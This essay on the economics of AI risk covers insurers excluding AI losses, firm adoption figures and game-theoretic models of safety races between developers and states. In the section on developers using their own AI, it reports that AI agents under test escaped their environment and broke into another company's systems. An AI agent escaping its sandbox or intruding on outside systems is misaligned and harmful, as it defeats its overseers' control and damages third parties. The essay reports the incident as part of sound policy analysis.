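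By contrast, cyber insurers, who cover losses from hacking and computer failures, have mostly not excluded AI. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026) found that they were clarifying how existing policies apply to AI more often than they were excluding it. In December 2026, the law firm Stewarts wrote in *When AI Goes Rogue* that exclusions for attacks by AI agents were still not widespread in this market. But the cover may be small. Infosecurity Magazine gives the example of a $5 million policy that pays only $500,000 on an AI claim. Cyber policies are also usually written for losses caused by intruders, so a firm whose own agent deletes its records may have no claim.

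#### New policies and their prices

Some insurers now sell policies specifically for AI. Munich Re agrees on a target error rate with the customer and pays if the system exceeds it. Armilla offers cover of up to $25 million for failures such as false answers, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million, both modest sums for a large firm.

Insurers struggle to set prices because AI losses vary so much. CSIS lists losses ranging from the 812 Canadian dollars that a chatbot's false answer cost Air Canada to a $1.5 billion copyright settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. In a survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, more than two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for policies that explicitly covered generative AI. That shows demand for cover, but insurers can't use it to estimate what the cover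 would cost to provide.

Insurers also worry that one fault in a popular model could affect thousands of customers at once. If 10,000 firms each have a 1% yearly chance of losing $1 million, and their failures are independent, an insurer covering them all can expect about 100 claims a year, and rarely fewer than 80 or more than 120. If the firms all use the same model and can only fail together, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The average cost is the same, but few insurers could survive the $10 billion loss. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a single loss of $400 million but not 10,000 connected claims.

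#### Whether exclusions slow adoption

CSIS argues that a lack of insurance effectively bars many businesses from an activity. It points to oil tankers, which need liability insurance to enter nearly all major oil ports. In 2012 the United States and its allies stopped most tankers from carrying Iranian crude by cutting off that insurance. But insurers have less power over AI than this comparison suggests, because firms can generally use AI without proving they are insured, unless a customer demands it.

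A firm also has to know that it has lost cover before the loss can make it more careful. Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*, reports Erin Kenneally's claim that most firms have not bought AI policies and many have lost cover without noticing. Kenneally has a commercial interest in the problem, because her company aims to supply insurers with evidence about AI risks. But if she is right, many of these firms bear more risk without becoming more careful.

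Even if insurers did offer cover, they might not enforce good safety practices. According to CSIS's summary of research by the law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity scholar Josephine Wolff, cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, asked for few precautions and rarely checked that customers had taken them.

Countries also differ in their policies on insuring AI. In March 2026, Chinese authorities issued guidelines to expand insurance for AI and other priority technologies. If American insurers stop covering AI and Chinese insurers do not, deployment will slow mostly in the United States.

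### What adoption figures can show

*The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) reports, from a Census Bureau survey of American businesses, that 18% of firms used AI in at least one part of the business between November 2025 and January 2026. These firms accounted for 32% of employment. Among very large firms in information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% used AI. Firms expected the overall figure to reach 22% within six months, and it was about 22% in July 2026. Adoption therefore grew about as much as firms had expected while insurers were seeking permission to exclude AI from coverage, although many of the exclusions had not yet reached customers' policies.

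Such figures can rule out a general refusal to use AI, but they cannot show how quickly firms would have adopted systems they fully trusted. A low figure may have nothing to do with trust, since a firm that sees no profit in AI has a reason to hold back even if the system is perfectly safe. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* warns that surveys may also miss AI built into other software.

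How firms use AI gives a better clue. In the Census data, 57% of firms that had adopted AI used it in three or fewer business functions. Researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, the University of Illinois and IBM surveyed 306 people who work on AI agents, systems that carry out a series of actions by themselves. According to TinyFish's *adoption rate is a dashboard metric*, 68% of the agents in real use took ten steps or fewer before a person intervened, and reliability was the main difficulty in developing them. This looks like the kind of distrust Erdil and Besiroglu described, in which firms use the system but keep people involved.

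TinyFish's *Market Pulse* reports that another study, of 51 successful deployments, found that 77% of the hardest challenges were organisational, such as getting staff to change how they work. The two results are compatible because people who build agents notice technical faults, while managers notice reluctant staff. A study of successes also leaves out projects that firms abandoned because the AI was unreliable. Neither study surveyed a representative sample of firms about why they had not adopted AI. The evidence suggests that distrust limits how much firms let AI do on its own more than whether they use it, but it doesn't show how much of the delay is due to distrust.

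### Harm to strangers and competition among buyers

Customers protect themselves, but they have much less reason to pay for the safety of strangers, like the drivers in the Volkswagen example. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that companies in many industries, from steamboats to meatpacking, competed by cutting safety when they could push the costs onto others and customers could not judge the danger. They think regulation has to correct this.

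Rare disasters are even harder for customers to prevent. Suppose a firm worth $1 billion saves $1 million a year by using an AI system that has a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of causing a disaster costing $200 billion. The firm can lose at most its own value, so its expected loss is $10,000 a year, and it keeps using the system. But the expected loss to society is $2 million a year, twice what the firm saves. If 10,000 firms make the same choice and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 10% a year, even though each firm judged its own risk correctly.

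Buyers also have more to lose by waiting when they compete with each other. The hospital in the example lost nothing by waiting a year, but a law firm may lose clients to a rival that uses AI to work faster. Narayanan and Kapoor describe similar arms races in legal services and scientific research, where each side uses AI to keep up with the other and society gains little. They also warn that if a person has to approve everything an AI system does, much of the benefit of automation disappears and a less safe system may win the market.

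### Developers using their own AI

A developer can use its own AI without customers' approval. The AI Futures Project argues that the obstacles to adoption mostly disappear inside AI companies, because their staff are skilled at using AI and face little regulation. It forecasts that these companies will use AI to speed up AI research and soon build far more capable systems. Customers could then be refusing to buy an older model while the developer uses a much more powerful one to build its next model.

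Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this would lead to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, because developers don't control many of the limits on building and using powerful systems. They also think most of AI's benefits and risks come from its use in the wider world. Even if they are right about the wider economy, a developer can do harm before it sells anything. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. CSIS notes that Hugging Face had no contract with OpenAI at the time, so it had little leverage over OpenAI.

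Customers can still influence how a developer uses AI internally, because they provide its income. If they buy less, the company has less money for research, and if a scandal could drive them away, it has a reason to be careful in its own laboratories. But a developer that expects internal AI to speed up its research may accept slower sales for a while, particularly if investors will replace the lost income.

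## Why might a rival remove the incentive to wait?

A company that spends another six months testing its system may lose the market to a rival in that time, whereas without rivals it could still sell the system afterwards. If the danger is a shared catastrophe, meaning one that hits every actor alike whoever caused it, waiting may not keep the company safe either, because the rival's system can fail just as badly.

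For a single company, waiting is worthwhile if (*p*0 − *p*1) × *L* is greater than *c*. A rival can change both sides of this inequality. The cost of delay, *c*, now includes the first-mover advantage, which is the extra gain from deploying before a rival does. On the left side, the chance of disaster may not fall at all while the company waits, because waiting does not make the rival's system safer.

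### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. The AI works as intended with probability equal to the winner's *s*, and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone.

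A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and his co-authors call enmity. A team doesn't mind who wins if *e* is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if *e* is 1.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning in place of a rival is worth *s* × *e*, because the AI works with probability *s* and the team then gains *e* over what a rival's success would have given it. But the team had a chance of 1/*n* of winning anyway, and in that case it has added ε to the risk of disaster for nothing. The gain and the loss balance when *se*/µ = 1/*n*, so each team chooses

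*s* = µ/(*en*),

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1.

In the formula, more teams and more enmity both lower safety. A higher µ raises it, because skill then decides most races and a team gains little by skimping on safety. The table gives the chance of disaster for µ = 1, calculated from the paper's formulas. Those formulas also cover teams that know their own capability and teams that know everyone's.

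| What teams know | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% | 80% | 60% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% | 83% | 72% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% | 83% | 67% |

Surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or each other's capability. A team without this information chooses a middling level of safety, but a team that knows it is weak takes large risks to compensate. When everyone's capability is public, the leading team's safety depends on its lead over the second team. If *e* is 1, a team with a lead of 0.1 chooses a safety level of only 0.1, which means a 90% chance of disaster, while a team with a lead of 1 chooses to be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues don't simply recommend secrecy, though, because it can also prevent the trust that would reduce enmity.

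The model leaves more room for self-interested caution than the paper's title suggests. Enmity, *e*, measures how bad a rival's victory is compared with a disaster. If disaster becomes twice as bad and a rival's victory stays as bad as before, *e* falls from 1 to 0.5. For two teams that know nothing, this reduces the chance of disaster from 50% to zero. Fear of a large enough disaster therefore restrains the teams, because a team that cuts its own safety makes the winning AI more dangerous.

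### A disaster that hits the winner and the loser

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025, revised 2026), David Tan considers two rivals, such as the United States and China, racing to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do all the intellectual work people can. He argues that the size of a shared catastrophe has no effect on when they deploy it.

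The rival that deploys first pays an investment cost *I*. With probability π the AI is safe, and the leader wins a prize worth *V*. Otherwise both rivals suffer a loss *D*. In the simplest case the second mover gets no share of the prize, so the two payoffs are

leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

follower: −(1 − π)*D*.

Each rival compares the payoff from leading with the payoff from following. Both payoffs include (1 − π)*D*, so that term cancels out, and leading is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

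In an invented example, the prize is 100, the AI has an 80% chance of being safe, the leader invests 10, and an unsafe AI causes a shared loss of 1,000. The leader expects 80 − 200 − 10 = −130, and the follower expects −200. Each rival would therefore rather deploy than let the other do so, because leading is better by 70. If the shared loss were 10,000, the leader would expect −1,930 and the follower −2,000, so the advantage of leading would still be 70.

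Tan describes the outcome with two thresholds for the value of the prize. A rival would rather lead than follow when the prize is worth more than the preemption threshold, *I*/π, which is 12.5 in the example. Deployment has a positive expected payoff for the leader when the prize is worth more than the survival threshold, (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π, which is 262.5. Tan calls the range between them the "suicide region", where a rational actor deploys even though it expects to lose by doing so. The region is 250 wide in the example. If the shared loss doubles to 2,000, the width doubles to 500, because the survival threshold rises while the preemption threshold stays the same. The larger loss lowers the expected payoff of deployment but doesn't make anyone less willing to deploy.

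A planner who cared about both rivals would be stricter than either of them. Each rival would lose 1,000 in the disaster, so the planner would count a loss of 2,000 and deploy only for a prize above 512.5.

In a nuclear standoff, a state that holds its fire usually survives, so waiting is worth about 0. If a first strike had the payoffs in the example, striking would be worth −130, so the state would hold its fire. A more destructive war would deter it even more. By contrast, Tan assumes that the other side will end the status quo, so his rivals cannot preserve it by waiting.

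In Tan's model, the probability of a disaster still matters, even though the size of the disaster does not. With a prize of 100 and an investment of 10, leading is better than following as long as π is above 10%, so the rivals keep racing until they think the chance of disaster is above 90%. A "warning shot", a limited disaster that reveals the danger, would therefore stop the race if it convinced both rivals that the AI would almost certainly fail, because neither would expect to collect the prize. This qualifies Tan's claim that a warning shot would do little to slow the race unless it led to new rules on liability or on sharing the prize.

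### When the size of the disaster matters again

Tan's result depends on the assumptions that the harm falls equally on both rivals and that the other rival deploys regardless of what the first one does. Changing each assumption in the example shows how much it matters. These calculations are not Tan's, although he discusses a liability like the one in the first calculation.

Suppose a failure also costs the deployer alone an amount *P*, through lawsuits, lost customers or damage to its own systems. Leading is now worth −130 − 0.2*P*, while following is still worth −200, so the company waits if *P* is above 350.

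That condition is hard for a private company to meet, because the loss has to be three and a half times the prize. A company worth 100 can lose at most 100, which lowers the payoff from leading only to −150, so it still deploys. Private harm can hardly outweigh a prize worth as much as the company, though it can outweigh a modest first-mover advantage.

Tan proposes to avoid this problem by requiring the leader to place a large sum with an independent custodian before deployment, which it would forfeit if it deployed without an independent safety certificate. He calculates that the sum would have to be 2*D*, or 2,000 in the example, to make a private actor as cautious as the planner. He concedes that nobody could deposit twice the cost of a global catastrophe, but points out that a smaller sum would still raise the threshold for deployment.

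In his formula, the leader loses the sum only if the AI fails, but in his description, the leader forfeits it for uncertified deployment even if nothing goes wrong. As with European fines, the amount needed depends heavily on what triggers the payment. If forfeiture is certain, a sum above 70 is enough to make the company in the example wait, compared with one above 350 if the company pays only when the AI fails.

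Drop *P* and suppose that waiting leads the rival to hold back too with probability *q*. If neither deploys, both get 0. Waiting is then worth −200 × (1 − *q*), which is better than −130 when *q* is above 0.35.

| Shared loss | Deploying first | Rival deploys first | Chance of the rival holding back that makes waiting better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | −20 | None is high enough |
| 1,000 | −130 | −200 | Above 35% |
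| 10,000 | −1,930 | −2,000 | Above 3.5% |
| 100,000 | −19,930 | −20,000 | Above 0.35% |

The size of the disaster now matters. When the shared loss is 10,000, a company should wait even if it sees only a one in twenty chance that its rival will do the same, because waiting can then prevent the disaster, and that is worth far more than the prize. Tan's cancellation is exact only when *q* is zero, so his argument applies to a company that fears an enormous catastrophe only if the company is almost certain its rival will go ahead.

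The two changes also reinforce each other. A private loss of 100 was too small to matter alone, but combined with the other change, it makes the company wait once *q* is above 0.25 instead of 0.35.

Tan summarises a model from RAND, an American policy research organisation, in which both sides choose whether to cooperate before the race begins. Restraint can be stable in that model if the harm from unsafe AGI exceeds the first-mover advantage. Tan replies that his own model describes a race already under way, in which the opponent's acceleration is a given. The example is consistent with both views. If each side is confident that the other will wait, each gets 0 by waiting and −130 by deploying, so both wait. If each expects the other to deploy at any moment, each gets −200 by waiting and −130 by deploying, so both deploy. Both outcomes are equilibria, and the payoffs alone don't determine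 which one occurs. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can pause because each expects the other to start racing if it doesn't pause.

### A rival that is months behind

Tan also assumes that the AI is equally dangerous whichever rival deploys it. This makes sense if both could deploy today, but less so if one needs another year, because in his model the chance of a safe outcome rises with the time spent on safety research.

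Suppose that chance has risen from 80% to 90% by the time the rival is ready. A company that lets the rival win now expects to lose 100 instead of 200. Deploying at once has an expected loss of 130, so the company prefers to wait even if it never earns anything. Waiting and deploying just before the rival is better still, with an expected payoff of 90 − 100 − 10 = −20. A lead therefore restores much of the value of waiting, as it did for the leading team in Armstrong and colleagues' model.

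Waiting benefits a company only while it leads, and the company has to know how long its lead will last. Tan expects reliable monitoring to help at first, because a leader that can see its rival is far behind has no reason to hurry. But as the rival catches up, the same monitoring can set off a sprint, in which one side deploys an unsafe system to avoid losing for good. A developer that thinks its AI is safer than its rival's also has an extra reason to deploy first, which Tan calls a "saviour premium".

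### What the second company gets

A company that comes second may lose less than Tan assumes. He expects the first AGI to give its owner military and economic dominance, leaving the follower with roughly nothing. That assumption fits a contest between states better than a market where a handful of companies already sell the most capable models.

If the follower receives a share *S* of the prize, Tan's preemption threshold becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)π), which rises without limit as *S* approaches one half. In the example, each rival would rather follow once *S* is above about 44%. Tan suggests a "windfall clause", an agreement under which the winner gives away part of its profits. In his model, the follower gets its share without paying the investment cost. If the follower had to pay the same cost to build its own system, leading would be better at any share below one half. A guaranteed payment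 therefore reduces the incentive to race more than a good chance of second place in the market does.

In *AI Safety and Competition*, a working paper from the Toulouse School of Economics, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) look at a more ordinary market, in which two firms can each deploy now or test their systems and deploy later. If a system is unsafe, the firm that deployed it pays a liability, so the private harm doesn't cancel out. A firm that deploys first and turns out to have a safe system keeps more than half of the market when its rival arrives, for example because it has learned from its users' data or because customers find it costly to switch.

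Consider the case in which tests find every fault. Suppose a system has a 52% chance of being unsafe, a safe system earns 1 in each period and an unsafe one costs 1. Deploying now loses 0.04 on average, since 0.48 − 0.52 = −0.04, so the two firms together do best if both test first. Suppose also that both systems are safe with a probability of about 36%. (This is higher than it would be if the risks were unrelated, because the firms use similar methods.)

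If the first mover keeps 70% of the market, going first gains a firm an extra 20% of the market when both systems are safe. That gain is worth about 0.07, which is more than the 0.04 benefit of waiting, so each firm deploys early whatever the other does. If the first mover keeps only 55%, the gain is about 0.02 and both firms wait.

At 60%, the gain is a little under 0.04, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. A firm that deploys alone bears the whole expected loss of 0.04, so it waits if its rival waits. If the rival deploys, the two split the market and the loss. Joining then carries an expected loss of only 0.02, so the firm deploys too, for fear of missing out. Both firms would be better off if both waited, and neither would then have a reason to deploy.

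In this model, unlike in Tan's, a larger loss from failure deters deployment. When the first mover keeps 70%, raising that loss from 1 to 1.2 is enough to make both firms wait. The results differ because of who bears the loss. Choi and colleagues assume that the deployer bears it and can end the damage by withdrawing the system, so their results suit a faulty product better than a shared catastrophe.

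They also find that competition can delay deployment. If tests are unreliable and the two systems are likely to share the same faults, each firm can learn about the safety of its own system by watching its rival's, so each has a reason to let the other go first. Sometimes neither deploys, although the firms would jointly earn more if both did. When the danger is high enough, rivalry makes no difference. In the version where a failure costs a firm as much as a success earns in one period, neither firm deploys early once the chance that a system is unsafe exceeds about 73%.

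A rival pushes a firm to deploy sooner mainly when the first firm to deploy keeps a large advantage, tests are good enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the danger is moderate. Under these conditions, the pressure is greater if the firms have similar technology, because a firm with a safe system is then more likely to face a rival that also has one.

### More rivals, and one that holds back

In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model a race in which a disaster would hit everyone. Each firm in their model divides scarce resources between safety and speed, and putting more into speed raises its chance of reaching AGI first. When the same total resources are spread over more firms, the industry puts more into speed and less into safety, so AGI comes sooner and is more likely to end in disaster.

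They also find a critical market size above which firms race even though AGI has a negative expected value for them, as in Tan's suicide region. Below that size, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI. In an article by her department at Chicago, the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a firm suffers the catastrophe whether or not it takes part in the race, so it might as well try to win.

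The effect of giving each firm more resources, such as computing power, depends on which side of the cutoff the market is on. More resources always bring AGI closer. They make it more dangerous in a large market but can make it safer in a small one, where firms that expect to benefit from AGI have reason to spend some of the extra resources on making it work. Limits on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe where only a few firms compete.

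Models differ on what happens as the number of firms grows. In earlier work, Polborn (2025) found that the danger appears as soon as there are two competitors, but that further competitors make everyone less reckless. Armstrong and his co-authors found that extra teams also reduce the danger in one case, when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters much more than risk-taking. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Going from one developer to two seems to matter more than going from five to six, but none of the models here shows that a crowded race is safe in general.

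In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) quantifies how much rivals speed each other up. He considers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI systems and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In his illustrative scenario, three racing companies cross this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that set one pace for all three in their joint interest, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would be about 4%.

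The companies in this scenario hurry because each ignores the losses a catastrophe would cause the others and each wants to be first. Gan calculates how much of the difference in risk would disappear without the contest for first place. The answer depends on which of the two causes is removed first. Removing the contest first eliminates more than 90% of the difference, and the average over both orders is 65%. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, the figures are 69% and 44%. In that less dangerous case, making companies account for the harm to others matters about as much as reducing the reward for being first.

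Gan takes the speed and danger of the race from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, then sets the strength of the contest so that each company puts half of its computing power into making its AI more capable. At that pace, another month of delay would reduce the cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly chances of disaster, by 0.083. Without a contest, a company would accept the delay for a reduction of only 0.0075, so the incentive to come first has to account for the difference. The model shows how strong that incentive must be if companies behave as the scenario says, but it gives no independent evidence that they do.

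He also describes a case in which rivalry would disappear. If every company published its research findings immediately, no company could get ahead. Each company's findings would immediately make everyone's AI more powerful, including its own, so it would bear all the extra hazard its research created. The companies would then slow to the pace of the common rule out of self-interest. Real companies publish late and keep much of their work private, so their open releases fall well short of this.

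According to the Harris School of Public Policy, the Chicago model implies that if one firm credibly commits to investing more in safety and moving more slowly, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off. The commitment has to be credible because a rival that suspects the firm of secretly keeping up its pace has no reason to slow down.

Gan is less optimistic. In his scenario, when one company adopts the common pace alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, and the industry gets only part of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. He adds that rivals' responses depend on how the market rewards that company and may not reinforce its restraint. Even if all three companies halved the share of computing power they devote to making AI more capable, the 18 months would become only about 22, because total computing power keeps growing.

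## When can rivals slow down without an agreement?

Two petrol stations on the same road can keep their prices high without discussing them, because each knows the other would match a price cut the same day. AI companies might slow down through similar tacit restraint, where each holds back because it watches the other and expects it to respond if it speeds up.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, shows when two rival firms can slow down without an agreement, assuming they care only about profit and face no government intervention.

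### Firms that can change speed at any time

Each firm chooses a speed of development at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds, so a pause leaves its capability unchanged, and it can resume at any time. Safety, which includes things like the state of alignment research and how well institutions have prepared, advances at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm's capability is at or below the safety level. Above that level, a disaster can happen at any time, and the hazard rate may rise as the gap between the two widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

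Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at rate β. Since α is larger than β, both firms earn more when they advance together. Both discount future profits at rate *r*. A firm can lose at most its own future profits, so the model already reflects that a company cannot lose more than it owns.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two patterns of behaviour, racing and pacing. In racing, both firms always go at full speed. In pacing, firms that are level with each other and with safety both advance at speed *g*, so they never enter the danger zone. If they are level with each other but slightly above the safety level, they pause until safety catches up. A firm that has fallen behind races, and the leader waits for it if waiting is in its own interest.

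Fudenberg and Koh express a changing hazard as one number, the "effective hazard". This is the constant hazard rate that would make a race from the safety level worth as much to the firms as the race they actually face. Their main theorem divides the effective hazard into three ranges.

| Effective hazard | Is racing by both an equilibrium? | Is lasting joint pacing an equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|
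| Below (1 − *g*)(α − β) | Yes | No |
| Between (1 − *g*)(α − β) and (1 − *g*)α | Yes | Yes |
| Above (1 − *g*)α | No | Yes |

Each cutoff is the hazard that equals the growth a firm gives up by slowing down. If both firms race instead of pacing, each firm's profit grows faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), because its rival's extra progress cancels part of its own. Both firms earn more by racing when the hazard is below this level. A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − *g*)α, because its rival's progress keeps hurting it. A leader whose rival will never slow down therefore gains from slowing down only if the hazard is above this higher level.

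### What a firm loses by slowing down alone

In one of the paper's examples, α is 2, β is 1, *g* is 0.5 and *r* is 3, which gives cutoffs of 0.5 and 1. The effective hazard is 0.9, which is between the cutoffs, so either outcome can hold. The unit of time is arbitrary. If firms discount profits at 30% a year, one unit is ten years and the hazard is 9% a year.

Suppose the leader is exactly at the safety level, and its rival is 0.1 behind in capability. If both race, the leader's profits are worth 1/(3 − 1 + 0.9) = 0.3448 for each unit of its current profit rate. If the leader slows to a speed of 0.5 while the rival keeps racing, the rival catches up after 0.2 units of time. The leader is safe until then, but its profit doesn't grow, because its own progress adds 2 × 0.5 = 1 to the growth rate and the rival's progress subtracts 1. After discounting, the leader earns 0.1504 in this period.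 Both firms then race, and the rest of the leader's profits are worth 0.5488 × 0.3448 = 0.1892 today, for a total of 0.3396. The leader would have been 1.5% better off racing from the start.

The same slowdown benefits the leader if the rival also slows down once it has caught up. Slowing down together from that point is worth 0.4 instead of 0.3448, which raises the leader's total to 0.3699. The next table repeats the calculation for a lower and a higher hazard.

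| Effective hazard | Leader races at once | Leader slows, rival keeps racing | Leader slows, rival then paces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.4167 | 0.3791 | 0.3699 |
| 0.9 | 0.3448 | 0.3396 | 0.3699 |
| 1.1 | 0.3226 | 0.3274 | 0.3699 |

At 0.4, slowing down is a mistake whatever the rival does. At 1.1, it benefits the leader even if the rival never responds. At 0.9, the choice depends on how likely the leader thinks the rival is to slow down too, but a failed attempt loses much less than a successful one gains. On these figures, a leader should try slowing down if it thinks the chance of the rival joining in is above about 17%, provided it goes back to racing if the rival doesn't.

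However, a firm has to try slowing down early, because capability that is already above the safety level keeps creating risk during a pause. If safety is far behind, the firms would face that risk for a long time without any growth, so each prefers to race even in the pacing pattern. In this model, a race can pass a point beyond which self-interest no longer stops it, even though the danger is greater than before.

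### What makes restraint easier or harder

The cutoffs rise with the rewards of development. Suppose a firm racing at full speed would double its profit every year if its rival stood still, which makes α about 0.69 a year. If *g* is 0.5 and β is half of α, pacing becomes possible only when the chance of disaster reaches about 16% a year, and racing stops being an equilibrium only above about 29%. Profits cannot double every year forever, but while they do, firms slow down only if the risk of disaster is high.

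Faster safety progress encourages pacing because firms that pace then give up less growth. Suppose the hazard is a constant 0.45 above the safety level. With *g* at 0.5, the lower cutoff is 0.5, which is above the hazard, so the firms race. With *g* at 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below the hazard, so pacing is an equilibrium and universal racing is not. Faster safety progress also makes racing less dangerous and therefore more attractive, but Fudenberg and Koh prove that the first effect is stronger under their assumptions about the hazard.

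Patience helps rivals slow down if the danger grows as the race goes on. A patient firm puts more weight on the later years, when a long race would put it far above the safety level. If the hazard is the same at any distance above the safety level, patience doesn't change the cutoffs.

Firms can also restrain each other by threatening to race. Suppose both pace until one deviates, and then both race forever. The threat is credible because once the race has started, neither firm gains by stopping alone. Fudenberg and Koh show that if the hazard never exceeds (1 − *g*)α, this threat can sustain permanent pacing exactly when pacing is worth at least as much to each firm as racing. The result holds for many kinds of profit, including profits that differ between the two firms.

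#### Hidden models

A threat to respond to racing works only if the firm making it can see its rival race. AI companies use models internally before they release them, so Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms whose capability becomes visible only when they deploy it, after a lag *L*. A firm can then race in secret and gain a lead of (1 − *g*)*L* before its rival notices. The rival can then start racing too, but it never catches up.

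With the example's numbers and a constant hazard of 0.9, joint pacing can survive a lag of up to about 0.61 units, or about six years if a unit is ten years. With a hazard of 0.6, it can survive a lag of only 0.09 units, or less than eleven months. When the hazard is a little above the lower cutoff, pacing is worth only slightly more than racing, so even a short period of secret racing is tempting. Above the upper cutoff, pacing can survive any lag.

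Firms may therefore gain by committing to reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh suggest an "embedded evaluator", an outside organisation such as the AI testing group METR that tracks a company's unreleased models. A company can invite one in without a treaty. But it isn't enough for only one company to do this, because that company still cannot see whether its rival is racing.

### A choice between cautious and accelerated development

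A much simpler model gives a similar result for states. In the RAND report *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose either to develop AGI at a baseline pace or to accelerate and neglect safety. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one country accelerates, the cautious one still comes first with probability *x*, below one half. If either accelerates, both bear a cost *c*, representing the harm from misuse, loss of control or war.

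Accelerating alone raises a country's chance of coming first from one half to 1 − *x*, so it gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). Restraint is stable if *c* is greater than this gain. In an invented case where *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, the gain is 0.2 × 80 = 16.

| Choices | Payoffs if *c* is 10 | Payoffs if *c* is 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Both cautious | 60 each | 60 each |
| Only one accelerates | 66 for that country, 34 for the other | 51 for that country, 19 for the other |
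| Both accelerate | 50 each | 35 each |

When the cost *c* is 10, each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, and they end up with 50 each instead of the 60 they would get if both were cautious. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When *c* is 25, each country does best by matching the other, whether the other is cautious or accelerates. Caution is the best response to caution once *c* exceeds 16, which is much less than the difference of 80 between first and second place, because a cautious country still has a good chance of coming first.

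In this model, mutual acceleration is an equilibrium however large the cost, because both countries bear the cost as soon as either one accelerates. The leader in Fudenberg and Koh's model can do better against a racing rival because it can make the whole world safe for as long as it stays ahead.

Abraham and colleagues also let the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives. In a prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, both countries accelerate in that round because neither can be punished afterwards. Since they will accelerate then whatever happens, neither has a reason to hold back in the round before, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. If nobody knows which round will be the last, the threat of responding with permanent acceleration can sustain restraint.

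Suppose *c* is 10, the products that each country develops along the way earn the same at either speed, and AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round. A country that breaks the restraint improves its odds only if AGI arrives in that round. After that, both countries accelerate, and both are certain to lose 10. The expected payoff is 51.6 for breaking the restraint and 60 for continuing it. The restraint holds until the chance that AGI arrives in the next round rises above 62.5%. Abraham and colleagues keep this chance constant, but they acknowledge that it may change as technology advances. If it rises towards certainty, the threat of mutual acceleration will no longer hold the countries back when the danger is closest.

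In each version, a country wants to accelerate if it believes that the other will, so Abraham and colleagues stress that countries need ways to verify restraint. They assume that both countries see the same risks and benefits. A later RAND paper on the United States and China, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), finds that mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth but that the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

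### When firms copy the winners

Firms may imitate successful competitors instead of calculating their best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models this with evolutionary game theory, in which strategies that earn more spread through a population. Firms race to complete a number of development steps. A safe firm moves at speed 1 and pays for its precautions. An unsafe firm pays nothing for safety and moves at a higher speed *s*, but with probability *p* a setback wipes out everything it has earned.

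In a short race for a huge prize, firms that are all unsafe win prizes *s* times as fast as they would if all were safe, but keep them only with probability 1 − *p*. Everyone is therefore better off safe if *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But safe conduct spreads only if it earns more for a firm that meets safe and unsafe competitors equally often. A safe firm shares the prize with a safe rival but loses all of it to an unsafe one, so *p* must be above 1 − 1/(3*s*) for safe conduct to spread.

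If unsafe firms are 50% faster, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. When the risk of a setback falls between them, the firms would all be better off if they all acted safely, but unsafe conduct takes over. Here the setback harms only the firm that acts unsafely, and even that firm may not become careful until it thinks a setback is more likely than not. Han and colleagues find the same thresholds when the firms share the setback.

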